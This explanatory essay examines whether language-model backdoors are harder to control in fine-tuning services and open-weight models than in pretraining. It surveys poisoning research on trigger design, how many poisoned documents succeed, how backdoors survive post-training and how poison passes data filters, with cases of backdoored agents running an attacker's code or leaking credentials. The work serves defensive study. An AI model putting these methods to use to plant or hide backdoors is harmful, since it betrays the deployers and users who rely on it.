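# Are backdoors harder to control in fine-tuning services and open-weight models than in pretraining?

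## What is a backdoor, and when can one be planted in a model?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that somebody has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a topic, a date or a way of formatting a request. Without it, the model answers as its users expect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first backdoor attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to put any picture with the patch into the class they had chosen.

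Several parties usually help produce a language model. One company pretrains it, another may fine-tune it, and a third may compress it and put it on a download site. Any of them could plant a backdoor, and none of them sees everything the others did. The points where someone could plant one are easiest to find by following a model from its first training run to its release.

### How a model gets made and passed on

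A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection between two simple processing units. Developers train the model by showing it examples and adjusting the weights whenever it gets something wrong, so nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. This causes much of the difficulty with backdoors, because a reviewer can read an ordinary program line by line, but a model contains only numbers, often billions of them. The weights that produce a hidden behaviour may also contribute to harmless behaviour.

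The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers gather text, mostly from the web, filter out duplicates and some of the harmful material, and train the model on the rest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. No team could read all the text. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

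Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but does not make it a good assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it on sample answers, then rewards it for answers that human raters prefer or that a program can verify. The developer also tries to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests during this stage.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, often by someone other than its developer. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. The starting model is called the base model, and anything made from it by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or editing is a derivative. A fine-tuning run can change all the weights, or it can leave them fixed and train a small added set called an adapter (LoRA is a common method). Adapters are small enough to share separately, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Security in the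 Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that they are commonly shared openly. Anyone who has both the base model and the derivative can subtract the base model's weights from the derivative's. Khilar (2026) explains in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the difference is exactly what the fine-tuning changed, though most of it concerns the ordinary task.

Where the fine-tuning happens matters. With a fine-tuning service, the provider keeps the weights. A customer uploads data, the provider trains the model on it and hosts the result, and the customer sends it questions over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them, whether or not the training data is public. Advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the leading closed ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus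 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

NIST classifies both fine-tuning through a service and fine-tuning an open-weight model as "model control", the ability to change a model's weights. Li and colleagues separate them, because a service's customer can only upload data and look at outputs, while someone with the weights can read and rewrite them directly. Their distinction seems more useful, because a provider can inspect uploaded data before training on it, but nobody can do the same when a person fine-tunes a downloaded model at home.

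### A formal definition and a harmless example

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, a study of AI agents that use tools and browse the web, define a backdoor with two policies. A policy is a rule that turns an input into probabilities over possible outputs or actions. Let *o* be the input, *t* the trigger and θ′ the weights after the attack. Then

$$
\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o \\ \pi^{*}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
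$$

where π† is the attacker's policy and π* is the normal one. A single set of weights contains both, and the trigger selects between them. The condition "*t* is in *o*" needs a loose reading. Li and colleagues find triggers in the literature that range from single words to long templates, themes and cues that carry across languages, and they suggest thinking of a trigger as a pattern of conditions instead of a fixed string.

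Suppose a firm that sells office equipment has a support assistant. Someone slips invented conversations into the assistant's otherwise genuine training data. In these conversations, a customer mentions the product code KX-417 and the assistant recommends a supplier called Norden. After training, the assistant handles jammed printers as well as before, but it recommends Norden when a customer mentions KX-417.

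The normal behaviour does not survive by luck. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) gives the attacker's training objective as a sum:

$$
\min_{\theta}\; \big[\, C(\theta) + \lambda\, B(\theta) \,\big]
$$

The attacker trains the model to find weights θ that minimize C + λB, where C is the average penalty for getting ordinary inputs wrong, B is the average penalty for failing to misbehave on triggered inputs, and λ sets how much the attacker prioritizes the backdoor. The model passes ordinary tests because training also minimizes C.

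### How to tell whether a backdoor, or a check for one, works

Suppose a tester who knows the code writes 200 questions that contain it, and the assistant recommends Norden in answer to 188 of them. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoored behaviour, is 188/200, or 94%. The tester also asks 1,000 questions without the code and gets 880 correct answers, a clean accuracy of 88%. If the assistant also scored 88% before the attack, its clean accuracy gives its owner no reason to suspect a backdoor. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) uses the same two ratios. For a backdoor meant to switch off refusals, it counts any non-refusal of a harmful request as a success.

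These invented figures are close to real ones. Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, and then planted a backdoor that made them agree with the user whenever a question began with a certain phrase. A working backdoor had a success rate near 100%, and the model's clean accuracy was about 88%.

A high success rate can overstate a backdoor's effect if the model sometimes behaved that way before it was poisoned. For example, the assistant might already have recommended Norden a third of the time, perhaps because Norden really is the best source for that product. Boisvert and colleagues ran experiments in which the trigger was itself a hidden instruction to leak data. Before fine-tuning on poisoned examples, their agents already obeyed it in 17% of tasks on one benchmark and 41% on another. Afterwards, the rates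 were 100% and about 92%.

One measure of a check is its false-positive rate, the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. Suppose the equipment firm screens 5,000 training conversations, 50 of them poisoned, and its filter flags 45 of the poisoned ones and 99 of the 4,950 clean ones. The false-positive rate is only 2%, but more than two thirds of the flagged conversations are clean, because clean conversations are so much more common.

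Real checks can do far worse. Boisvert and colleagues ran four filter models over their agents' training data. On one benchmark, the filter GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 7.8% of the poisoned items and 51.8% of the clean ones, apparently because the tasks legitimately contained addresses and card numbers. A check based on weight differences caught every malicious case, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks on one benchmark and all of them on the other.

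Unlike the tester with the 200 questions, the firm that runs the assistant does not know the code and has no realistic chance of guessing it. Khilar's main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about six billion billion four-token phrases.

### What a backdoor is not

People often mix up backdoors with three other problems that call for different remedies.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its restrictions forbid. The user exploits a weakness left by training, without changing the weights. To plant a backdoor, by contrast, an attacker needs access to the data, the weights or the accompanying files beforehand. The two overlap in poisoned models described by NIST, where a single word or phrase acts as a universal jailbreak for anyone who knows it.

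Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training more broadly. Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift, and it needs no trigger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the main findings: Qi and colleagues saw the damage even after fine-tuning on benign data, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200, and Zhan and colleagues did something similar to a closed model through its fine-tuning service. Because the change shows on any harmful request, a tester can find it by making a few. A backdoor would go undetected in the same test. One attack can produce both, so finding the general damage does not rule out a backdoor.

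A backdoor is also different from ordinary malicious code. Some model files can run a program on the computer that loads them, and according to Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, the scanners on the big download platforms concentrate on this danger. Such code attacks the computer directly, regardless of what the model answers. A backdoor works through the model's answers, or through its actions if it is an agent, so it still works on a fully patched computer.

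### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker has openings at every stage from the gathering of data to the final download.

1. Web text for pretraining. It may be enough to publish pages that a developer will later collect, or to buy a lapsed web address that a public dataset still points to. The number of poisoned documents needed can be small.

2. Post-training data. Developers get sample answers and ratings from large numbers of people, and some of those people may be hostile.

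3. A customer's fine-tuning data. The customer may be the attacker, or may be a victim who bought or collected bad examples. Boisvert and colleagues added poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean records of an agent using tools. Forty had no effect and 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, but 100 gave 97%. In another experiment they never touched the dataset. They tampered with the tools and web pages that a stronger "teacher" model visited while it was producing training examples, and the teacher's mistakes went into the data.

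4. The weights. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune a backdoor into it, or write the link between trigger and behaviour straight into the numbers. An attacker can also publish a backdoored adapter and wait for others to merge it into their own models. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, adds malicious changes to the training code as a further route. Direct editing may be less dependable than early demonstrations suggested: when Li and colleagues tested several attacks under the same conditions, weight-editing methods that had succeeded on earlier models lost much of their effect on modern open-weight ones.

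5. The files shipped with a model. Fogel and colleagues altered only the chat template, a short program that puts a conversation into the format that a model expects. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy on triggered questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable change on other questions. Strictly speaking the model itself is untouched, and a search of its weights would turn up nothing. The person using it sees the same thing as with any other backdoor.

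### What it means to control a backdoor

Control covers five abilities, including preventing, detecting and removing a backdoor. For the support assistant, preventing the backdoor means keeping the KX-417 conversations out of the training data, or unauthorised edits out of the weights. Detecting it means finding out that the assistant has a hidden preference, normally without knowing the code. Removing it means getting rid of the preference while keeping the assistant useful. NIST lists pruning, retraining and further fine-tuning as ways to remove a backdoor, but notes that researchers designed most defences for image classifiers.

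Tracing a backdoor means establishing which upload, web page or file it came from. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which works back from an attack seen in use to the malicious examples in the training set, so only someone with that training set can use it. Recalling a backdoor means withdrawing or replacing every affected copy of the model.

A party can have some of these abilities and lack others. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users corrupted it in less than 24 hours by feeding it bad material. This was poisoning without a backdoor, because there was no trigger. Microsoft had failed to prevent it but could take the chatbot down at once, because it ran the service. A developer that has published its weights cannot take down copies on other people's computers. But anyone who downloads those weights can search them for signs of tampering,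 which the customer of a hosted service cannot do. The answer to whether backdoors are harder to control in fine-tuning services and open-weight models than in pretraining may therefore differ among the five abilities, so each has to be considered separately.

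## Who has to trust whom when the maker of a model does not finetune it?

Somebody who rents a finished assistant from the laboratory that built it has one organisation to trust. If another firm fine-tuned the assistant, there are two, and the second firm had to trust the first before it began. Many chains are longer than that. Eight roles matter for backdoors:

- A data supplier provides text, sample answers or recordings of an agent at work. It may be a company, a crowd of paid raters or the owner of a web page.
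- The base-model developer does the pretraining and usually the post-training.
- The provider of a fine-tuning service is often the base-model developer itself.
- The customer wants a model adapted to its own needs, and either uploads data to a service or fine-tunes a downloaded model itself.
- A hosting site, such as Hugging Face, stores model files for others to download.
- A maker of derivatives alters a published model and passes on the result.
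- The deployer puts the model to work in a product or an organisation.
- The end user asks it questions or depends on its answers.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) divides AI supply chains into six groups, including the companies that supply computing infrastructure. The longer list is more useful here because it separates the parties that can alter a model's weights from those that only store or use them.

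*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) reports that each party typically sees only the part it manages, and that usually nobody can observe the whole. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains that a firm can see little of anyone beyond the partners it has contracts with, a limit Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon".

### What each party can see

The table compares three arrangements. "Sees" means that a party has technical access, although a contract may forbid its staff to look.

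| | One laboratory does everything | Fine-tuning service | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the pretraining data? | The laboratory | The developer | The developer, and others only if it publishes the data |
| Who sees the fine-tuning data? | The laboratory | The customer and the provider | Whoever does the fine-tuning |
| Who sees the base weights? | The laboratory | The provider | Anyone |
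| Who sees the final weights? | The laboratory | The provider | Whoever does the fine-tuning, and anyone who gets a copy |
| Who sees the live traffic? | The laboratory | The provider, and the customer for its own product | The deployer |
| Who can withdraw the model? | The laboratory | The provider | Each holder, for its own copy only |

A fine-tuning service looks much more like a single laboratory than like an open-weight release, because one organisation, the provider, still holds the weights and can switch the model off.

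A developer that releases a model's weights loses most of its sight of how the model is used and nearly all of its control over it, because nobody can recall a released model, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. According to a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, closed models frequently come with a provider's guardrails and monitoring, while open-weight models often come as files alone, so the deployer may have to supply its own protections.

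Some firms are trying to build an option between fine-tuning services and open-weight models. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside protected hardware, has released a draft standard under which a customer runs a model on its own machines but the weights stay encrypted. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the machines get the decryption key only after proving that they meet conditions set by the model's builder, who can withdraw access later. OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on real hardware, but its public test suite uses synthetic evidence, and the check cannot detect the use of a key that an attacker has already extracted from a chip. Even if the standard works, it helps only developers who have not published their weights.

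### Four ways for the trust to fail

A dishonest customer can upload poisoned data to an honest provider, which then unknowingly trains a backdoor into its own model. The victims are the people the customer harms with the model's answers, if it wants a private way around the model's refusals, or the users of the customer's product, if it builds the model into one.

The provider has the best chance of noticing a backdoor, since it holds the data, the weights from before and after training, and the traffic, but it doesn't know the customer's purpose. Suppose the office-equipment firm's assistant, which recommends Norden whenever someone mentions KX-417, had been trained through a service. A provider reading the conversations would see a firm teaching its assistant which supplier to suggest for a product, which plenty of honest customers also want. Researchers have tested how much a customer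 can hide in uploaded data.

A provider can also use defenses that nobody else in the chain can. In BackdoorAlign, a method by Wang and colleagues that Li and colleagues describe, the provider adds safety examples to the customer's data, each beginning with the same secret string of 150 random tokens, and then puts that string in front of every request. This in effect plants a benevolent backdoor, and eleven examples were enough to restore the model's safety to nearly its original level. Wang and colleagues designed the method to repair general damage to safety training, so it may not stop a customer's backdoor. It is also poorly suited to downloaded weights, because whoever runs the model can leave the string out.

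An honest customer is in a worse position when the publisher is dishonest. Boisvert and colleagues model an attacker who releases backdoored base weights and does not need to know what data the victims will later fine-tune them on. The backdoor harms the customer and its users. The customer can test the weights for as long as it likes, but it lacks the trigger, the training data and a clean version of the same model. Subtracting the base weights from a derivative's weights does not help when the base itself is suspect. Testing the published file may not be enough either, because a model can behave normally as released and turn malicious when the user compresses it, as Egashira and colleagues showed in work reviewed by Li and colleagues.

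The publisher may also want the customer's data. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) considers a publisher who hides extra logic in the code files that come with a model. The customer controls its own training scripts and private records, but it has to run the publisher's files to load the model. Once the customer puts the fine-tuned model online, the publisher tries to extract the secrets by querying it. A firm that fine-tunes on its own machines to protect its records could therefore still have them stolen. A customer of a dishonest fine-tuning service would have even less to inspect than someone who downloaded a bad model, because it could examine only the model's answers.

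Even if everyone who handles the model is honest, they may train it on bad data. An attacker only needs to sell them data or tamper with a source they use, as in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments. The victims are the firm that uses the data and the firm's own users. The firm and the provider, if there is one, can both read the records, but neither can reliably tell the bad ones from the good. Each may also assume that the other has checked them. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance backed by security agencies from eight countries, warns that third-party arrangements can leave responsibilities unclear and create security gaps.

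A common precaution is to compare hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. NIST recommends them for data downloaded from the web, where an attacker might have taken over an address. But a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the supplier published. As NCSC-NZ notes, it does not cover changes made before publication, so a file from a dishonest supplier would pass the check. A laboratory that does everything itself has the same problem with its pretraining data, so this limitation is weak evidence that backdoors are harder to control when different organizations make and finetune a model.

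The last possibility is a dishonest redistributor between an honest developer and an honest deployer. Developers usually publish weights at full precision, and volunteers compress them into the smaller files that people run. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most common format for compressed models, across about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories. They also found that users treat high download counts as a sign of safety. A backdoor added at this stage harms the deployer and its users, and the developer may be blamed for it.

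The two honest parties, the developer and the deployer, could each notice tampering. The developer knows what it released, but it has no list of the copies and no reason to inspect each one. The deployer has the altered file, but comparing its hash with the original's wouldn't reveal tampering, because compression changes the weights and the hashes would differ even if the redistributor were honest. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise firms to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning they should use a cryptographic signature to confirm where a file came from before testing what it does. They also advise recording any unsigned model as an open risk.

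This kind of tampering is cheap. According to the same Help Net Security report, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the company ran the model inside a coding tool, the trigger made the model leak a project's credentials.

### One model on its way to a hospital

These kinds of trust add up. For example, a hospital might hire a contractor to build an assistant that drafts discharge letters from doctors' notes, and the contractor might start from a compressed copy of a laboratory's open-weight model.

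The laboratory pretrained its model on web text and post-trained it on sample answers from several vendors. It filtered the text and read a small part of it, and it trusts that nobody tampered with the text or the answers. It then publishes the weights with a report on its safety tests, and after that it does not know who has the weights.

Someone outside the laboratory may download a model's weights, compress them to a quarter of their size and upload the result under the model's original name. That person trusts that the laboratory planted no backdoor and that compression will not activate a hidden one.

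The contractor picks this file because it fits on the hospital's computers and has 40,000 downloads. The contractor trusts that the file is the laboratory's model, made smaller but otherwise unchanged, with the original chat template. The download count is poor evidence of this because it shows that many people have used the file, and perhaps that few have complained, but not that anyone has compared it with the original.

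Next, the contractor trains an adapter on 6,000 old letters from the hospital and 2,000 invented ones bought from a data supplier. The hospital trusts the contractor with its patients' records, and the contractor trusts the supplier. The contractor reads a few dozen of the bought letters, finds them convincing and uses all 2,000.

When the contractor delivers the model, the hospital tests it on 500 notes and the doctors approve 480 of the letters. This is good evidence about ordinary letters, but for everything else the hospital relies on the contractor's account of the base model, the data and the training. The hospital could ask NCSC-NZ's question about how a supplier makes sure that nobody has maliciously modified a model. The contractor can answer only for its own work and otherwise pass on what the stranger wrote on the download page.

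Finally, a doctor signs a letter, trusting that it leaves out nothing important. The patient who takes it home trusts the doctor and has probably never heard of the laboratory, the stranger or the contractor.

Six months later, a pharmacist notices that the letters omit a warning about bleeding whenever the notes mention a certain painkiller. The hospital can switch off its copy the same afternoon, but finding the source is harder because the contractor will not name its data supplier and the stranger has closed the account. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists reasons why firms further down a supply chain don't learn of a risk, and several could apply here: a firm may keep what it knows confidential, it may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from two firms' contributions combined. Asking for explanations may not help much. *AI Supply Chains* (2025)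 argues that an explanation gets less reliable when a firm has to base it on explanations from the firms before it.

Because the weights are open and the hospital now knows the trigger, it can test prompts that mention the painkiller on the laboratory's original, on the compressed file and on the compressed file with the adapter. A customer of a closed service could not make this comparison. If the omission appears only in the last of these, the contractor's data probably caused it, though the adapter and the compression could also have caused it together. So tracing the backdoor may be quite feasible once someone has found it. If the fault lies in the compressed file, though, recalling it would be hard, because thousands of other users may have it too and nobody has a list of them.

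The number of handovers is not a simple measure of risk. NCSC-NZ says compression and fine-tuning can disrupt malicious changes to a model, so the stranger or the contractor might have weakened a backdoor by accident. But NIST cites studies in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and extra safety training.

### The argument that divided chains are worse

The argument that backdoors are harder to control when several parties make a model has four premises and a conclusion.

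1. To control a backdoor, a party needs knowledge of what went into the model, authority to reject data, change the weights and withdraw copies, and the last move in training, so that nobody alters the model after the party has checked it.
2. A laboratory that pretrains, fine-tunes and hosts its own model has knowledge, authority and the last move.
3. When one party makes a model and another supplies the fine-tuning data or does the fine-tuning, no single party has all of them.
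4. Provenance records, behavioural audits and checks of the weights do not fully make up for what each party lacks.
5. Therefore, backdoors are harder to control in fine-tuning services and open-weight models than in pretraining.

Premise 1 resembles a proposal in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* to allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The premise is probably too strong for some of the five abilities that make up control. Microsoft needed only one of them, authority, to take down Tay, and the hospital could switch off its assistant without knowing where the fault came from.

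Whether premise 2 holds depends on what counts as knowing the data. A laboratory has its pretraining data, but nobody can read trillions of tokens. The contractor could have read all 2,000 bought letters in a few weeks. If knowing the data means having examined it, the party that fine-tunes a model may know its fine-tuning data better than the laboratory knows its pretraining data.

Premise 3 fits open-weight models better than fine-tuning services. A service's provider has the authority, acts last, and can read what the customer uploads. It doesn't know only the customer's purpose and the data's history. If providers can detect harmful uploads without knowing either, the premise gives little reason to think that services are harder to control.

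Being the last to finetune a model may also be less of an advantage than premise 1 assumes. Li and colleagues review a method by Gloaguen and colleagues in which a publisher prepares a model so that the victim's ordinary fine-tuning activates the backdoor. The publisher doesn't need to know the victim's data. The experiments covered only models with up to three billion weights, and success fell sharply when the victim's task conflicted with the hidden behaviour. Still, a contractor who finetuned such a model last would activate the backdoor by doing so.

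## How well can a developer control poisoning of the pretraining data?

The baseline is a single developer that gathers its own text, pretrains and post-trains a model, and hosts it. The attacker is an outsider who can only put text on web pages that the developer's crawler will collect.

This attacker has limited knowledge of the training and limited control over it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can get documents into the corpus, the text that the developer trains on, but cannot choose the order in which the model sees them. It also doesn't know the model's architecture or how the model splits text into tokens, and it has no influence over post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker also doesn't know the clean data, the system prompt or the chat template.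 The attacker can't test its poison on the real model. At best, it can poison a small model of its own, but the result may not carry over.

The developer has the corpus and runs the training. It also acts last, so whatever the attacker plants has to survive post-training. If somebody finds a backdoor, the developer has only one model in one place to withdraw. The argument that backdoors are easier to control in pretraining requires the developer to have knowledge, authority and the last move. The developer clearly has the authority, but it is open to question how much it knows about its data and how much acting last helps.

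### How much poison does an attacker need?

Before 2024, researchers had mostly poisoned large language models after pretraining, because pretraining one costs so much. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. They then post-trained the models on clean data. They tried four attacks, each on separate models:

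- Denial of service, in which the trigger makes the model produce gibberish. This persisted through post-training, and some models answered every triggered prompt with gibberish.
- Prompt theft, in which the trigger makes the model repeat private text from its instructions. This persisted too. In models with more than a billion weights, it leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models did.
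- Belief manipulation, in which the model favours one product over another or repeats a false fact. This also persisted, and it needs no trigger.
- A jailbreak, in which the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. Post-training overwrote this one. The trigger still changed the model's answers, which often broke down into nonsense, but they were not measurably less safe.

Gibberish was cheap to plant. It persisted when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the tokens, or one in 100,000.

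Even that is a lot of text at commercial scale. It comes to 110 million tokens for a model that needs 11 trillion. If an attacker always had to control a fixed share of the corpus, the largest models would be the safest because they have the largest corpora.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that it fails, at least for backdoors that produce gibberish. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, including three runs of every combination they tested. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, and each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100.

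The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, and the largest models trained on 260 billion, so the share of poison was

$$
\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%
$$

When the smallest model was trained on its usual amount of text, the same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the corpus. The poison was more than twenty times as dilute in the largest models' training data but worked about as well. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the dilution.

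It is easy to read too much into the well-known figure of 250 documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the planted behaviour was producing gibberish, not stealing data, and that the largest model was much smaller than today's frontier models. Gibberish also reveals the backdoor the first time an ordinary user hits the trigger. An attacker with a more useful aim would want a subtler behaviour, which might take far more poisoned documents to plant.

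### Does post-training protect the model?

Until recently there was some reason to think that later training would remove or weaken a backdoor planted in pretraining. Ordinary safety training had overwritten the jailbreak backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted. Souly and colleagues found that more clean pretraining could also weaken a backdoor. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. When they then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate slowly fell, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test realistic post-training. Other researchers had shown that a backdoor can survive safety training, but they had inserted it after pretraining, with access that an outsider on the web doesn't have.

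Hu and colleagues have since run the missing experiment. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% poison, and then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. This post-training used sample answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practice on command-line tasks that a program could mark. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server, and the attacker could change that program at any time.

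They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. The user's request would supply that path, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the model's release. The table gives attack success rates after all post-training, averaged over three runs.

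| Model size | Company path, at least once in 32 tries | Company path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 tries, because an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try figures are a better guide to what happens when one user makes one request, and at about half they are still alarming. These figures are averages, and individual runs varied widely. With the company path, the success rate over 32 tries for the middle-sized model ranged from 24% to 84%.

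For the largest model and the company path, the rate over 32 tries averaged only 30% before any post-training, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It rose to 92.0% after training on sample answers, and was 91.3% after the preference stage and 92.7% at the end. In this case post-training made the backdoor usable rather than weakening it. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and the finished agents never ran the attacker's command on ordinary command-line requests.

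These successes took a lot of poisoned data. A 0.1% share of the corpus was roughly 500,000 documents, judging by the length of those in the smaller experiments. When Hu and colleagues used 250 documents, the backdoor failed completely in all five runs. Their documents were much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, though, so 2,500 of them, about half a million tokens, make a fairer comparison. With that many, the trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on no more than 1.4% of prompts. Each of these smaller experiments was run only once, and the results varied widely. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the three models scored 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, in order of size. It is unclear from these results whether a backdoor that triggers a dangerous action needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus, but it seems to need far more poison than one that triggers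 gibberish.

The backdoor of Hu and colleagues got stronger with model size, but in another experiment, post-training removed more of the poisoning's effect in larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used invented web comments to make small models prefer one brand to another. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the preference shifted by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million weights) and their largest (1.3 billion). After clean training on sample answers, 7.4 points of that shift remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest.

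The two results may be compatible. A preference for a brand has no trigger, and clean post-training contains many ordinary questions and answers that could shift that preference back. But it almost never contains an attacker's trigger, so it rarely contradicts the planted rule. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that clean training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting what it learned about the trigger. The same explanation might account for the failed jailbreak. Safety training teaches the model to refuse many harmful requests, and those refusals may carry over to requests that contain the trigger. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

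So post-training is not a dependable defence against poisoned pretraining data, though it may still overwrite behaviours that it directly trains against. Frontier models are far larger than any in these experiments. Hu and colleagues expect large models to be at least as vulnerable, but they measured none with more than 4 billion weights. They also left out a stage that many developers add between pretraining and post-training, in which the model trains on high-quality text.

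### Can the developer keep the poison out?

If developers can't rely on post-training, they have to stop poison before training starts. They already filter web text heavily, though mainly for quality. A typical pipeline extracts the main text from each page, checks its language, applies simple rules about things like length and repetition, scores its quality with a small trained model, and removes near-duplicates.

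Graf and colleagues estimated how often a poisoned comment would get through. They did not post anything on real sites. They swapped poisoned text for genuine comments in saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran the pages through the pipeline behind Dolma 3, an open corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed all the filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a page picked at random would carry the poison into the corpus:

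$$
0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%
$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The true number could be higher, because some sites protect against bots in ways that a saved page does not show. It could also differ for other developers, whose pipelines are mostly secret.

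The filters rejected 94.5% of the poisoned pages that reached them, but they also rejected 92.8% of the pages with their genuine comments still in place. They were removing poor web pages, and the poison made little difference to the rejection rate.

Filters also let through real attempts to spoil training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, serves plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes. The mistakes have no trigger, but they have to pass the same filters as a backdoor would. Human reviewers found errors in about two thirds of a sample of its code, but 93.6% of the code passed the filters used for StarCoder2, an open model for programming, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files.

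How much of its text survived filtering varied across three public corpora. About half passed the filters of C4, 13% passed those of FineWeb, and 0.1% passed those of DCLM. The DCLM filters also let through only 0.2% of genuine technical documentation, so their low rate is weak evidence that they can detect poisoning. For a different tool, modest changes to a page's layout moved its survival rate in the FineWeb pipeline anywhere from 0% to 92%. The same researchers also tested three published poisoning attacks, including a jailbreak backdoor. In every case, the poisoned documents passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean originals.

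Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026 already contain 564 distinct documents from three such tools. The researchers also found one page of generated nonsense among more than 443 million documents from the released version of FineWeb, far fewer than 250. They did not train models on any of the material, so its effect is unknown.

Deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly repeated documents, helps against attackers who reuse the same text. One home-made tool served the same few pages under many addresses, and deduplication cut its 179 captures to 55 documents. But Poison Fountain generates new text for every visitor, and all 14 of its captures were different. Graf and colleagues found that deduplicating whole documents made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page.

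The pretraining data is too large for people to read in full. Someone who reads 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 36 million tokens, so reading eleven trillion would take about 300,000 years of work. A language model reads much faster, but it may not notice what is wrong. Researchers gave six models the same instructions as the human reviewers of Poison Fountain. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.92.

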